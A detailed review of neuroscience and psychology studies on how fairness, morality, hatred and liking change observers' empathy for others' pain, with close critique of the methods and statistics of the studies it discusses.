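# How Moral Judgement and Social Context Change Empathy for Others' Pain

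## What empathy for pain is and how it is measured

Empathy for pain is a person's response to someone else's pain. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the term broadly to include feeling something of the other's pain, understanding it, and caring about the person in pain. The response depends on the injury and on who is injured. Suppose a woman sees a car door close on a man's fingers. If the man is her brother, she winces, pulls back her own hand and runs to him. If he is a driver who swore at her a minute ago over a parking space, she may feel much less, and perhaps some satisfaction. *The Social Neuroscience of Empathy* (Singer and Lamm, 2009) describes a study that produced a similar contrast with electric shocks. Men's brains responded to the pain of a fair player in a game but showed no such response to the pain of an unfair one.

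In this example, the woman is the observer and the man is the sufferer, whom many papers call the target. A modulation of empathy is a change in her response caused by something other than the pain itself, such as his swearing at her.

### The parts of the response

When a nurse vaccinates a four-year-old girl and she screams, the people nearby can respond in different ways. A baby in the waiting room starts to cry without knowing that the distress began with someone else, which is emotional contagion. The girl's father feels something like her pain and knows that he feels it because of her, which is affective sharing. Her grandmother doesn't share the pain but feels tenderness and wants things to go better for the girl, which is empathic concern, also called sympathy or compassion. Her older brother can't bear the noise and walks out into the corridor. He feels personal distress, a discomfort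 of his own that he can relieve either by helping or by leaving. The nurse works out that the girl is more frightened than hurt, which is perspective-taking and is possible while feeling very little.

Most people in that room would have several of these responses at once, which is why the words are easily confused. Singer and Lamm use "empathy" only for affective sharing, and their definition has four conditions: the observer is in an affective state, the state resembles the sufferer's, it arose from observing or imagining the sufferer's state, and the observer knows that the sufferer is its source. The crying baby doesn't meet the last condition, and the grandmother doesn't meet the second because tenderness does not resemble pain. Singer and Lamm give another example in which the feelings don't match. Someone who notices that a colleague is jealous of him may feel sorry for the colleague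 but will hardly become jealous himself.

The parts of empathy also affect behaviour differently. A torturer needs a good sense of what his victim feels but has no concern for the victim. In an experiment that Singer and Lamm review, participants watched videos of patients undergoing a painful sound treatment. They reported more personal distress and less empathic concern when instructed to imagine themselves in the patient's place than when instructed to concentrate on the patient's feelings. The difference matters for the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which links empathic concern to helping for the sufferer's own sake.

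A person can also catch a feeling without understanding it. Zaki and Ochsner (2013), in *Neural sources of empathy*, give the example of someone crying after winning an Olympic gold medal. An observer who goes by the face will see grief, while one who goes by the situation will see joy. In their own imaging work, observers who relied on the face engaged a set of brain regions that hardly overlapped with the set engaged by those who relied on the situation.

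### What the measures pick up

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect, and the only common one in which observers state what they think or feel. Lamm, Nusbaum and colleagues (2007), in *What Are You Feeling?*, showed 23 volunteers photographs of needles entering hands and of a capped needle lying beside a hand. The volunteers answered either "How much does it hurt?" or "How unpleasant is it?" on a slider from 0 to 100. The injections averaged 65 for intensity and 69 for unpleasantness, compared with 1 and 9 for the capped needle. The two scales correlated at 0.77, so people do not clearly distinguish intensity from unpleasantness.

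The wording of a question affects what the answer measures. In *Approach or Avoidance?*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked observers how severe the pictured person's pain was and, separately, how unpleasant their own feelings were. The severity rating is a judgement about the sufferer, so an observer who suspects exaggeration can lower it without feeling any differently. The unpleasantness rating does report a feeling, but that feeling could equally come from affective sharing or from personal distress. Participants also know that decent people are supposed to mind when others are hurt, which may influence their answers.

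Skin conductance is harder to fake. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, and electrodes on two fingers register the change within seconds. The change indicates arousal but not whether the feeling is pleasant, since alarm, pity and glee can all increase arousal. Recordings from the facial muscles help distinguish pleasant from unpleasant feelings, because smiling and frowning use different muscles. Using such recordings and other bodily measures, the psychologist John Lanzetta's group found that people in a competitive game responded with pleasure when their opponent lost and with displeasure when the opponent won. Skin conductance alone could not have distinguished these reactions from sympathetic ones.

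Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nerve cells. It locates rises in brain activity to within a few millimetres, but the signal does not peak until five to seven seconds after the event. fMRI studies of empathy for pain go back largely to an experiment by Tania Singer and colleagues, *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004). They recruited couples and put the woman in the scanner with an electrode on her right hand. Her partner sat next to the scanner, and a mirror let her see his hand. A coloured flash on a screen indicated whose hand was about to receive a painful shock. She saw no wound or grimace, so her response to the flash signalling his shock came from knowing what it meant.

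Two regions were active both when she received a shock and when the flash signalled one for him: the anterior insula, a fold of cortex on each side of the brain, and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface between the hemispheres. This activity was stronger in women with higher empathy scores. The posterior insula and the sensorimotor cortex, which register the bodily details of a stimulus, responded only to her own shocks. Singer and colleagues concluded that empathy involves the unpleasantness of pain but not its sensory side.

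Later work has softened the second half of that conclusion. Fallon, Roberts and Stancak (2020), in *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing*, pooled 39 imaging studies in which 1,112 people saw others in pain, and compared the results with a database from 180 studies of people who were in pain themselves. The overlap included the anterior insula and the cingulate, but also somatosensory cortex, which maps touch on the body. A picture of a needle in a finger, unlike a coloured flash, gives an observer a place on the body to attend to.

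Event-related potentials (ERPs) show the timing of brain responses more precisely than fMRI does. Researchers record electrical activity at the scalp while an observer sees many painful and harmless pictures, then average the recordings so that activity unrelated to the pictures cancels out, leaving a wave that lasts about a second. Its peaks are named for their electrical direction (N for negative, P for positive) and rough order. N1 and N2 fall between about 100 and 300 milliseconds after the picture appears, and P3 begins at around 300. The late positive potential (LPP) is a slower wave, which *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* measured between 400 and 1,000 milliseconds.

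The usual interpretation is that N1 and N2 reflect automatic affective sharing, while P3 and LPP reflect later, more deliberate evaluation. The review *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy* sets out this view, and Zhao, Chen and Meng (2025) repeat it in *Neurological mechanisms of empathy for distress*. It is contestable, however. Huang and colleagues treat N2 as a sign of threat detection, so that a larger N2 means an impulse to avoid the painful sight. If the wave differs between painful and harmless pictures at 250 milliseconds, the brain has distinguished them by then, but the difference doesn't show whether it did so through affective sharing or threat detection.

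### Why shared regions do not prove a shared feeling

Brain activity in the couples experiment did overlap, but this does not establish that the woman felt some of her partner's pain. An fMRI image consists of voxels, small cubes of tissue that each hold a vast number of nerve cells. A voxel could contain some cells that respond to one's own pain and others that respond to another person's, and the image would still show a single shared region. Singer and Lamm raise this difficulty themselves, and add that most voxels in the insula and cingulate do not overlap.

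Even if the same cells did respond in both cases, the inference would still be shaky. The anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex respond to much besides pain, so activity in them does not by itself indicate pain. Fallon and colleagues note that these regions are among the most often active in fMRI experiments of every kind, including experiments on attention and arousal. *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?* (Timmers, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar network in empathy for states other than pain.

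Multivariate analysis partly addresses the mixed-voxel problem. Researchers train a classifier to separate two conditions by the pattern of activity across many voxels, then test it on new data. The key test is cross-classification, in which they train the classifier on responses to people's own pain and test it on responses to others' pain. If it succeeds, the two patterns have something in common.

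The main evidence against a shared pattern comes from *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016). Participants looked at pictures of injured hands and feet, imagined the injuries happening to themselves, and rated the pain. The researchers tested the Neurologic Pain Signature, a brain pattern that co-author Tor Wager and colleagues had derived in 2013 from responses to painful heat. It distinguished strong physical pain from weak, but not high picture ratings from low. The researchers then built a second pattern that predicted the picture ratings but failed on physical pain. This pattern drew on regions such as the temporoparietal junction, which is involved in working out what other people think and feel. They concluded that physical and vicarious pain share no representation in the brain.

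Other teams have found the opposite. In 2011, Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported that a classifier trained on right insula activity during felt heat could recognise seen pain, and vice versa, although participants only had to say whether each picture showed a left or a right hand. In 2020, Zhou and colleagues built a pattern from brain responses to pictures of hurt limbs and pained faces, and it distinguished levels of real heat pain.

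The disagreement may partly reflect who was scanned. Up to a quarter of people report feeling pain when they see others in pain. Li, Racey and colleagues (2024), in *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, applied the physical-pain signature to such people and to others. The signature's value was higher for painful than for harmless pictures in 45 of the 57 people who report feeling others' pain (79 percent) and in 25 of the 43 who do not (58 percent; chance is 50 percent). In a further sample of 71 people not screened for this trait, the signature did not distinguish painful from harmless pictures. Krishnan and colleagues' pattern for seen pain performed even worse, distinguishing the pictures in only one condition, with 61 percent accuracy.

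The same group followed this with a study using shocks, *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2025). They scanned 64 people while cues announced shocks to them or, supposedly, to the experimenter. A classifier trained on participants' own pain recognised the experimenter's pain better than chance in the cingulate and the right insula. Yet a classifier trained directly on the experimenter's pain could not distinguish it from no pain in any region. Li and colleagues suggest that the signal from another's pain was weak. Even if so, a signal too weak to identify another's pain is weak evidence that such pain reuses the pattern of one's own.

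Drugs that block the brain's opioid system provide further evidence, as they alter responses both to one's own pain and to another person's, according to the 2025 study.

Such an intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, although opioids affect unpleasant states in general. Together, the findings make some overlap likely, especially in people who say they feel others' pain. But none of them shows whether people share another person's pain specifically or a more general unpleasantness or alarm.

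### Modulation as a difference of differences

To show that empathy depends on who is hurt, it is not enough to compare responses to two people in pain. An observer may respond differently to the two before anything has happened to either of them. Researchers therefore subtract the response to a harmless picture from the response to a painful one, separately for each sufferer, and then compare the results:

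(pain − no pain) for sufferer A, minus (pain − no pain) for sufferer B.

In an invented example, an observer rates from 0 to 100 how unpleasant it feels to look at three people's hands, sometimes with a needle going in and sometimes with a cotton bud resting on the skin.

| Sufferer | Needle | Cotton bud | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| A colleague who lied to her | 50 | 20 | 30 |
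| A neighbour she finds repellent | 80 | 20 | 60 |

The modulation between the friend and the colleague is 60 − 30 = 30 points, because the needle adds half as much unpleasantness when it enters the colleague's hand. She rates the needle in the neighbour's hand as the most unpleasant of all, but only because she dislikes looking at him in any condition. Once her baseline rating of each person is subtracted, his pain adds as much unpleasantness as her friend's, so the modulation relative to the friend is zero.

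*Scarcity mindset reduces empathic responses to others' pain* varied the observer's mindset rather than the sufferer. Painful pictures raised the LPP over harmless ones by 2.43 microvolts in people induced to think in terms of scarcity and by 3.91 microvolts in people induced to think in terms of abundance. The modulation is the difference between these, about 1.5 microvolts. The scarcity group also had a larger N2, but this was true for both painful and harmless pictures, so it is not evidence of a change in empathy for pain.

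### When context takes effect

The woman at the car door might never respond fully to the driver's pain, because her opinion of him shapes her response from the start. Or she might first flinch just as she would for her brother, then reduce the response a moment later. Both accounts predict that she ends up feeling less, but they differ on whether her response is already weaker in the first fraction of a second.

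The idea of an automatic response with a later adjustment draws on Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal's perception–action model. In this model, attending to another's state automatically activates the observer's own representation of that state, meaning without effort or awareness, unless something inhibits it. Singer and Lamm review two relevant experiments. When observers counted the hands in painful pictures instead of judging the pain, their insula and cingulate no longer responded. In an ERP version of the task, counting left an early response intact and changed mainly a late one, as the adjustment account predicts. But only the early response correlated with how much pain observers perceived and how unpleasant they found it, which is unexpected if the later evaluation determines the final response.

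Lamm and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 people to test how attention and appraisal affect responses to others' pain. In the attention experiment, participants rated either the intensity or the unpleasantness of the needle injections. Rating intensity increased activity in the somatosensory cortex on the side of the brain opposite the injected hand. Rating unpleasantness produced almost no increase in regions tied to emotion, perhaps because these regions respond to a needle whatever the observer is asked to judge.

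In the appraisal experiment, participants saw photographs that supposedly came from a local hospital. Some showed a painful injection of anaesthetic into a hand, and others showed a biopsy needle entering a hand that was already numb. Participants knew which was which and rated the numb hand's pain close to zero, but their insula and cingulate still responded to it. The right anterior insula responded less to the numb hand than to the painful injection when participants judged intensity, and activity rose in regions that help separate one's own reaction from another's situation. The response in visual cortex did not differ. Lamm and colleagues interpreted this as an automatic reaction to a threatening sight, which knowledge then reduced.

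They also took it as a reason to doubt that insula activity means sharing the patient's feeling, since a numb hand has no feeling to share. That goes a little too far, because their cover story told participants that the biopsy was still unpleasant for the patient, and participants rated it so. Some of the response may have reflected that discomfort. A second result supports their doubt better. People who scored high on a questionnaire about emotional contagion had stronger insula and cingulate responses to the injections, but scores for empathic concern showed no such relation, so insula activity is poor evidence that an observer cares.

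fMRI is too slow to order events within a second, so evidence on when social context affects empathy for pain comes mostly from ERPs, and the findings conflict. In *The mutual influences between working memory and empathy for pain*, the difference in N2 between painful and harmless pictures depended on the social distance of the sufferer, at least when observers had little else to hold in mind, which suggests an early influence. *Social Exclusion Down-Regulates Pain Empathy at the Late Stage of Empathic Responses* reports that being excluded had a later effect, in P3 and LPP.

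Neither pattern is decisive. Observers often know who the sufferer is before the painful picture appears, so they may already be paying less attention to a person they dislike. This could produce an early difference even if their response to what they do take in is automatic. An unchanged N2 supports late adjustment only if N2 responds to pain at all. In *Altered neurophysiological responses during empathy for pain in insomnia*, N2 did not differ between painful and harmless pictures. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, an experiment with real shocks, only P3 and the late potentials differed between painful and painless shocks. Quite possibly, some influences act early and others late, in which case each needs its own test.

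### Small samples

Conflicts of this kind are to be expected from small experiments. The 39 imaging studies that Fallon and colleagues pooled averaged between 28 and 29 participants, and one had 12. Lamm and colleagues excluded one participant for head movement and analysed 17 in their numb-hand experiment. The shock experiment in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* was based on 20. Small studies miss real effects, and the effects that reach significance in them tend to look larger than they are.

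This affects modulation more than it affects the basic response to pain. Suppose a painful picture raises some measure half as much for a stranger as for a friend. The modulation, which is the difference between the two responses, is then half the size of the response for the friend. Calculating it takes four averages instead of two, so the variance doubles if each average has the same independent noise. The number of participants required is proportional to the variance and inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it is 2 × 4 = 8 times as large. If 20 people are enough to detect the response to a friend's pain, detecting the modulation with the same reliability would take 160.

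ERP researchers can choose among many ways to analyse their data, which makes chance findings more likely. *Neuronal Correlates of Empathy*, a systematic review, counted 72 ERP measures covering 23 components, and researchers also differ in which time windows they use and whether they take a peak or an average. The measures are also noisy. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* reported a split-half reliability of 0.68 to 0.78 for the LPP. This is respectable for a single condition, but reliability falls when researchers subtract one condition from another.

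Meta-analysis can make up for small samples only when there are enough comparable studies to pool. Fallon and colleagues pooled comparisons of painful and harmless sights, so their result concerns the basic response, not how other factors change it. Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2025) found 19 usable imaging studies of bias between social groups, whose results converged on the left anterior insula and the medial prefrontal cortex.

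## Pain of fair, unfair and immoral people

People often care less about someone's pain if that person has behaved badly, and sometimes they enjoy it. *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others* (Singer, Seymour and colleagues, 2006) looked for both reactions in the brain. Participants played a game for money with a fair and an unfair partner, then had their brains scanned while the partners received electric shocks.

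### A trust game followed by shocks

Sixteen men and 16 women each played repeated rounds of a game with two strangers, who were actors working for the experimenters. The participant started each round with 10 points, worth money later, and could keep them or send them to the actor. The experimenters tripled whatever the participant sent. The actor then sent back between 0 and 10 points, which the experimenters also tripled. If a participant sent all 10 points and the actor returned 10, the participant ended the round with 30. If the actor returned only 2, the participant ended with 6, which was 4 fewer than if they had kept the original 10. One actor returned large amounts and the other small ones.

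Afterwards, both men and women rated the fair actor as fairer, but also as more agreeable, likeable and attractive. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of fairness from that of liking. It also cannot separate moral judgement from a personal grudge, because the unfair actor had cost the participant money.

The scan followed the method of the couples experiment, with one actor on each side of the scanner. The colour of an arrow showed who would receive a shock six seconds later, and the depth of the colour showed whether it would hurt. Each person received ten painful and ten painless shocks in random order, so the unfair actor suffered no more than the fair one. The two actors were always of the same sex, and male and female pairs appeared equally often with male and female participants, so a sex difference could not result simply from men watching men.

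When the fair actor was in pain, the anterior insula responded in both sexes. The anterior cingulate cortex responded clearly in women but only marginally in men. When the unfair actor was in pain, women's insula response was slightly but not significantly smaller. Men showed no increase in insula activity, and the difference between their responses to the two actors was significant.

The men also had more activity in the left nucleus accumbens, a brain region that responds to rewards, when the unfair actor was in pain than when the fair one was. In questions after the scan, men expressed a stronger desire for revenge than women, and the men with the strongest desire had the largest increase in nucleus accumbens activity. Singer and colleagues concluded that men, at least, empathise with fair opponents and favour the physical punishment of unfair ones.

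Singer and colleagues used a lenient statistical threshold in the regions of interest, p < 0.005, uncorrected for the number of comparisons. If the actors' conduct made no difference, about one voxel in 200 would still pass that threshold by chance. They had chosen the regions in advance, which limits the opportunities for a false result, but each region contains many voxels.

The averages that illustrate the men's missing response are also biased. They come from the points in the insula that responded most strongly to the participant's own pain and to the fair actor's. Random noise that raised a point's response to the fair actor made that point more likely to be selected, which exaggerates the gap between fair and unfair. Because this bias applies to both sexes, it does not explain why the men's results looked different from the women's.

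### Whether men and women differed

Singer and colleagues directly compared men and women for the nucleus accumbens but report no such comparison for the insula. Their evidence for a sex difference in empathy is that fairness had a significant effect on insula activity in men and no significant effect in women, which is not enough to show that the effects differ.

To claim that one effect is larger than another, researchers have to test the difference between them, which statisticians call an interaction. The same difference of differences measures modulation. *Banishing "Black/White Thinking"*, an article on teaching statistics, gives an example. Drug A keeps mice on a rotating rod for an extra 25 seconds on average, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) of 10 seconds. Drug B keeps them on for an extra 10 seconds, with the same standard error. Drug A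 has a significant effect (p = 0.012) and drug B does not (p = 0.32), but these results don't show that A works better. The difference between the drugs is 15 seconds, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 seconds, and a difference that size would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

The mistake is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* (Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney, 2021) examined 147 articles published in 2019. In 53 of them, researchers claimed that a treatment or other factor affected males and females differently, but only 16 of the 53 presented a significant interaction.

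The direct comparison for the nucleus accumbens is better evidence, but it may have its own bias. Men had more activity than women at the point where the men's effect had appeared. If Singer and colleagues tested that point because the men's effect was largest there, their choice biased the comparison towards men, because the largest effect is probably partly due to chance.

The correlation with revenge has a related weakness. Singer and colleagues used regression to search for regions whose activity increased with the desire for revenge. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) explain in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* why such a search exaggerates correlations. As an illustration, they checked 3,315 stocks and other securities over ten trading days, averaged only those whose price changes best matched temperatures on an Alaskan island,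 and obtained a correlation of −0.87. Searching a brain scan selects voxels in the same way, so the true correlation in these 16 men is probably weaker than the reported one.

Singer and colleagues called for further experiments to confirm the sex difference. They suggested that physical punishment might appeal more to men than a financial or psychological penalty would, or that men might play a larger part in enforcing social norms. There is also reason to doubt that women are generally less vengeful, since *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* cites a meta-analysis that did not support the claim that women are more forgiving than men.

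The closest later replication supports the effect of conduct but not the sex difference. In *Perceived reputation of others modulates empathic neural responses*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2016) gave participants records of how other people had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate with or betray the other. Participants then watched these people receive painful or painless stimulation. The participants' anterior insula and cingulate responded less to the pain of people with a record of betrayal. Zheng and colleagues report this effect for participants as a whole, not for men alone.

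In *Is Brain Activity during Action Observation Modulated by the Perceived Fairness of the Actor?*, another team used a similar game but replaced the shocks with ordinary hand actions. Participants disliked the unfair player and adjusted their own play accordingly. Yet their brains responded strongly to both players' actions, and fairness had at most a subtle effect. Disliking someone evidently does not weaken the response to everything that person does, so a large effect of fairness on the response to pain would need an explanation specific to pain.

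### Immoral strangers

The unfair actor had cheated the observer personally. In *Moral judgment modulates neural responses to the perception of other's pain*, Cui, Ma and Luo (2016) tested whether knowing that a stranger has done wrong is enough to change the neural response to that stranger's pain. Their 28 participants, half of them men, first read two news reports, one about terrorists who killed passengers at a train station and the other about students who donated blood.

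In each trial, the label "Killer", "Blood Donor" or "Unidentified" appeared for one second. After a short pause, participants saw a picture of a hand, forearm or foot in a painful or harmless situation and imagined that it belonged to the person named. There were 120 pictures, each shown three times. Participants answered 96 percent of the occasional attention-check questions correctly. They rated the killer's morality 2.3 and the blood donor's 8.1 on a scale from 1 to 9.

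Cui and colleagues recorded ERPs and predicted a change in the N2, which in this experiment fell between 240 and 290 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Painful pictures produced a larger N2 than harmless ones when the label was "Blood Donor" (p < 0.001) or "Unidentified" (p = 0.017), but not when it was "Killer" (p = 0.244). The interaction between label and picture was also significant (F = 3.502, p = 0.044).

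This is modest evidence, since a p value that low would occur in about one experiment in 23 if the labels had no effect. It is strengthened by the fact that the researchers predicted the result, rather than choosing the most favourable of the five waves they measured. The follow-up tests are also consistent with a change in the response to pain. The N2 did not differ between labels for harmless pictures, but for painful ones it was largest for the blood donor, smaller for the unidentified person and smallest for the killer. So it seems that a good reputation increased the response and a bad one reduced it.

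It is less clear that immorality was responsible. A killer is both immoral and dangerous, and participants had just read about terrorists. Cui and colleagues themselves suggest that staying emotionally detached from immoral people keeps observers alert to a possible threat. To separate immorality from danger, an experimenter could compare an embezzler, who is immoral but poses little physical danger, with someone who unknowingly carries a deadly infection, who is dangerous but blameless. The embezzler's pain should produce a smaller N2 than a neutral person's if immorality matters, and the infected person's pain should do so if danger matters.

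Cui and colleagues later asked the same participants to rate each label's emotional intensity and its valence, meaning how positive or negative it was. "Killer" and "Blood Donor" were about equally intense, so intensity alone cannot explain their opposite effects. But "Killer" was much more negative, at 2.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.9 for "Blood Donor". The researchers found no linear relation between the ratings and the N2, and concluded that intensity and valence had no influence. That inference is too strong, because an unpleasant word that affects everyone about equally can change the average response without producing much of a correlation.

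*Effect of doctor–patient news-induced moral judgments on pain empathy* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used more realistic material. In China, where patients' violence against doctors often makes the news, 14 people read reports of patients harming doctors and 16 others read reports of patients rewarding doctors. All participants then saw pictures of painful and harmless situations, and imagined that the body part shown belonged to either the doctor or the patient in the story.

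After the reports of violence, painful pictures of the patient produced a smaller P3 (1.88 versus 3.24 microvolts) and a smaller LPP than harmless ones. After the reports of gratitude, painful pictures of the doctor produced a larger P3 and LPP than harmless ones. Li and colleagues interpret this as reduced attention to a wrongdoer's pain and increased empathy for someone who has received praise.

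Several of the results do not fit a simple effect of morality. Participants had rated the grateful patients as highly moral, at 8.25 out of 9, yet neither these patients' pain nor that of doctors whom patients had attacked significantly increased either wave. Across all conditions, painful pictures produced smaller waves than harmless ones, whereas Cui and colleagues found a larger late wave for painful pictures. This difference in the basic response to pain makes changes in it hard to interpret. Li and colleagues acknowledge that mood is another possible cause, because people who have just read something upsetting may turn away from more pain, whoever is suffering.

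The published statistics are also inconsistent. For the P3, Li and colleagues report an interaction between news, person and picture with F(1, 29) = 4.914 and p = 0.027. With 29 degrees of freedom, which should reflect the number of participants, p would be about 0.035. The reported p value and effect size both fit 784 degrees of freedom. An analysis would have that many if it treated all 840 electrode averages (30 people × 4 conditions × 7 electrodes) as independent observations. But electrodes on the same head pick up much the same signal, so counting them separately can make a chance difference look reliable. For reaction times, the paper reports an F of 1.049 with p below 0.001, but the correct p value would be about 0.31. These results should count for little until someone reanalyses the data.

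The two ERP experiments also differ in the timing of their effects. Cui and colleagues found an effect of morality on the N2 and report none on later waves. Li and colleagues found their effect in the later waves but did not analyse the N2, citing a meta-analysis that cast doubt on whether it measures empathy for pain. Even an early effect would not resolve the timing, because participants in both experiments knew in advance whose body they would see.

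### Stronger responses to hated people

*Witnessing hateful people in pain modulates brain activity* (Fox, Sobhani and Aziz-Zadeh, 2013) found that the insula and cingulate responded strongly to the pain of people whom the observer hates. The researchers had expected very little response, reasoning that it should be weaker still for hated people if it is already reduced for disliked ones.

The researchers recruited 19 Jewish men and analysed data from 16. They chose only men because of Singer and colleagues' result, so their experiment cannot test for sex differences. The men first learned the life stories of eight people, played by actors. Four were violent or racist anti-Semites and four were tolerant and likeable. The men rated the anti-Semites' likeability at 9.9 on average and the others' at 29.3, on a scale from 8 to 40. In the scanner, they watched videos of each person receiving either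 an injection in the palm or a touch from a cotton swab.

The anterior insula, the cingulate and part of the somatosensory cortex were more active when an anti-Semite received the injection than when a likeable person did. The more a man disliked the anti-Semites, the more active his insula was while he watched them in pain (correlations of about 0.53 on the left and 0.56 on the right). These correlations avoid the problem that Vul and colleagues describe, because the researchers outlined each region by its anatomy rather than by selecting the voxels that fitted best. The estimates are still imprecise, because the study included only 16 men.

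The responses to anti-Semites and likeable people did not differ when a cotton swab touched their hands, so the activity depended on the needle and not on hatred alone. But the main analysis found no significant response to the likeable people's pain in any region of interest, and Fox and colleagues report no test of the interaction. A second analysis, based on the peak of the signal, did find an overall response to pain, but it was weaker for likeable people. The researchers advise caution for this reason. Because the experiment barely detected the ordinary response to a likeable person's pain, it gives a poor estimate of how much larger the response to a hated person's pain is.

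Even so, the result casts doubt on insula activity as a measure of caring. These men told interviewers they felt good watching a neo-Nazi receive the injection, so it would be wrong to conclude from their scans that they cared more about neo-Nazis than about tolerant people. Fox and colleagues suggest that an enemy's pain attracts more attention because it matters more to the observer's own safety. Anger or disgust could also contribute, since the insula is active in both.

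### Caring less or paying less attention

The men in the trust game may likewise have cared less about the unfair actor, paid less attention to his pain, or both. Counting hands also stops the insula and cingulate from responding to painful pictures, presumably by distracting observers rather than making them care less. The increased activity in the nucleus accumbens suggests that the men noticed the unfair actor's pain, but it does not show that they attended to it as closely as to the fair actor's.

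After reading about violence, participants in Li and colleagues' study correctly identified 90 percent of the painful pictures when imagining the patient and 95 percent when imagining the doctor. They may have paid less attention when imagining the patient, but the researchers do not report a test of the difference in accuracy, and it could be due to chance.

Attention could explain the results of both the trust game and the experiment with anti-Semites if people lose interest in a cheat once the game is over but keep watching an enemy who remains dangerous. However, this explanation was made after the results were known, and it could fit almost any result unless researchers measure attention separately. They could use eye tracking or a surprise test of how well observers remember each person's injuries.

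The idea that people care less about wrongdoers is plausible, but these brain studies support it only indirectly. Participants rated how fair, moral or likeable the sufferers were, and in one case how much they wanted revenge. None of the studies reports ratings of how sorry they felt for the person in pain, which would be the obvious measure of empathic concern. Such ratings have their own problems, but they would at least separate an observer who looks away from one who watches closely and does not mind. (Whether an observer should mind is a further question.)

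### Pleasure at a wrongdoer's pain

Schadenfreude is pleasure at another person's misfortune. The brain evidence for it comes from the striatum, a group of structures that responds to rewards. In the trust game, activity increased in men's nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum, while in the experiment with anti-Semites the increase was mainly in the upper part.

This difference is a problem for one of Singer and colleagues' suggestions. An earlier study had found activity in the upper striatum when people punished cheats themselves. Singer and colleagues proposed that the upper striatum is involved when people choose an action that brings a reward, and the lower striatum when they only see a signal of one. But the upper striatum was more active in Fox and colleagues' participants, even though they only watched.

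Activity anywhere in the striatum does not prove pleasure either. Fox and colleagues cite studies in which it responded more to unpleasant pictures than to pleasant ones. The men's own statements are better evidence. They are more credible because Jewish men have little reason to hide their dislike of neo-Nazis, whereas people in other experiments might be ashamed to admit that they enjoyed someone's pain. Recordings from the facial muscles could test such statements.

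Singer and colleagues interpret the pleasure as satisfaction at seeing justice done. The fair and unfair actors received the same shocks, so this interpretation requires that the men saw the unfair actor's shocks as deserved even though the actor's conduct had not caused them. People do seem to think this way about accidents, from a young age.

In *Causes and Consequences of Schadenfreude and Sympathy*, Schindler, Körner and colleagues (2015) interviewed children aged about three to eight while showing them picture stories. In one story, Sarah climbs a tree to pick plums and throw them at her brother, then falls. Children reported more schadenfreude when she fell after throwing the plums than when she fell before. Across the studies, they reported more schadenfreude and less sympathy when the character pursued an immoral goal or was responsible for the accident. They also reported more schadenfreude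 when they disliked the character.

These are direct reports of feeling, which the brain studies mostly lack, but they have limits. The interviewers knew the hypotheses, and the children's ratings of how serious an accident was depended partly on who told the story. The misfortunes were also mild, and Schindler and colleagues note that schadenfreude gives way to worry when an injury is severe. A child who laughs when Sarah falls might stop if she does not get up. People can also enjoy the misfortune of someone they envy, so pleasure at another's pain is not always a moral reaction.

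People who take pleasure in a wrongdoer's pain may also feel sympathy for the wrongdoer. In the study that included the story about Sarah, four-year-olds' ratings averaged 3.20 for schadenfreude and 2.98 for sympathy on a five-point scale. The averages do not show whether the same children felt both, but if some did, more pleasure would not by itself mean less sympathy.

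## Likability, blame and credibility in judging pain

In the experiments with shocks and injections, observers knew that the procedure hurt. In ordinary life, people often have to decide whether someone is in pain at all. Suppose a man tells a colleague that his back hurts too much for him to help her move a desk. She may suspect that he is making it up, believe him but assume the pain is mild, or accept that he is in agony and not care because he once took the credit for her work. Her opinion of him can affect whether she believes he is in pain, how severe she thinks it is, and how much she cares.

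### Liking and estimated pain

*When you dislike patients, pain is taken less seriously* (De Ruddere, Goubert and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people see less pain in someone they dislike. Forty volunteers first looked at photographs of six patients with shoulder pain. Each photograph appeared nine times with a word describing the patient's character. The words were favourable for some patients ("honest", "friendly"), neutral for others ("reserved") and unfavourable for the rest ("hypocritical", "arrogant"). The volunteers then watched two-second videos of the same patients' faces during physiotherapy tests and marked each patient's pain on a line from none to the worst possible. The patients and their pain were real, but the researchers made up the traits and gave the same patient different traits for different volunteers.

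The words changed how much the volunteers liked the patients but had no overall effect on the pain ratings. Volunteers gave lower ratings to patients with unfavourable traits than to the others, but only when the patient's face expressed strong pain. Ratings did not differ between patients with favourable and neutral traits, so liking a patient did not raise the estimate.

A low estimate of someone's pain can come from response bias, which lowers all ratings but preserves the differences between them, or from poor sensitivity, which means the ratings distinguish poorly between weaker and stronger expressions of pain. De Ruddere and colleagues found that volunteers were less sensitive to disliked patients' pain, but found no difference in bias.

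They suggest that very strong expressions look exaggerated, so observers rely on their opinion of the patient instead. If so, dislike should make it harder to tell strong pain from mild pain, but not mild pain from none. The loss of sensitivity did not differ significantly between these comparisons. Inattention would explain this result better, since an observer who looks less closely at a disliked face could confuse any two levels of pain. With only 40 volunteers, though, the experiment may have been too small to reveal a difference.

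The traits also affected both how likable and how credible the patients seemed. A hypocrite is more likely than an honest person to exaggerate, so a volunteer who discounted a hypocrite's grimace was not necessarily being unfair. Using only traits such as "arrogant", which have little to do with honesty, would show whether dislike alone lowers estimates of pain. The result depends heavily on two people, because only one man and one woman among the six patients showed strong pain. The researchers asked volunteers to estimate the patients' pain but did not ask how sorry they felt for them.

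### Recognising pain without minding it

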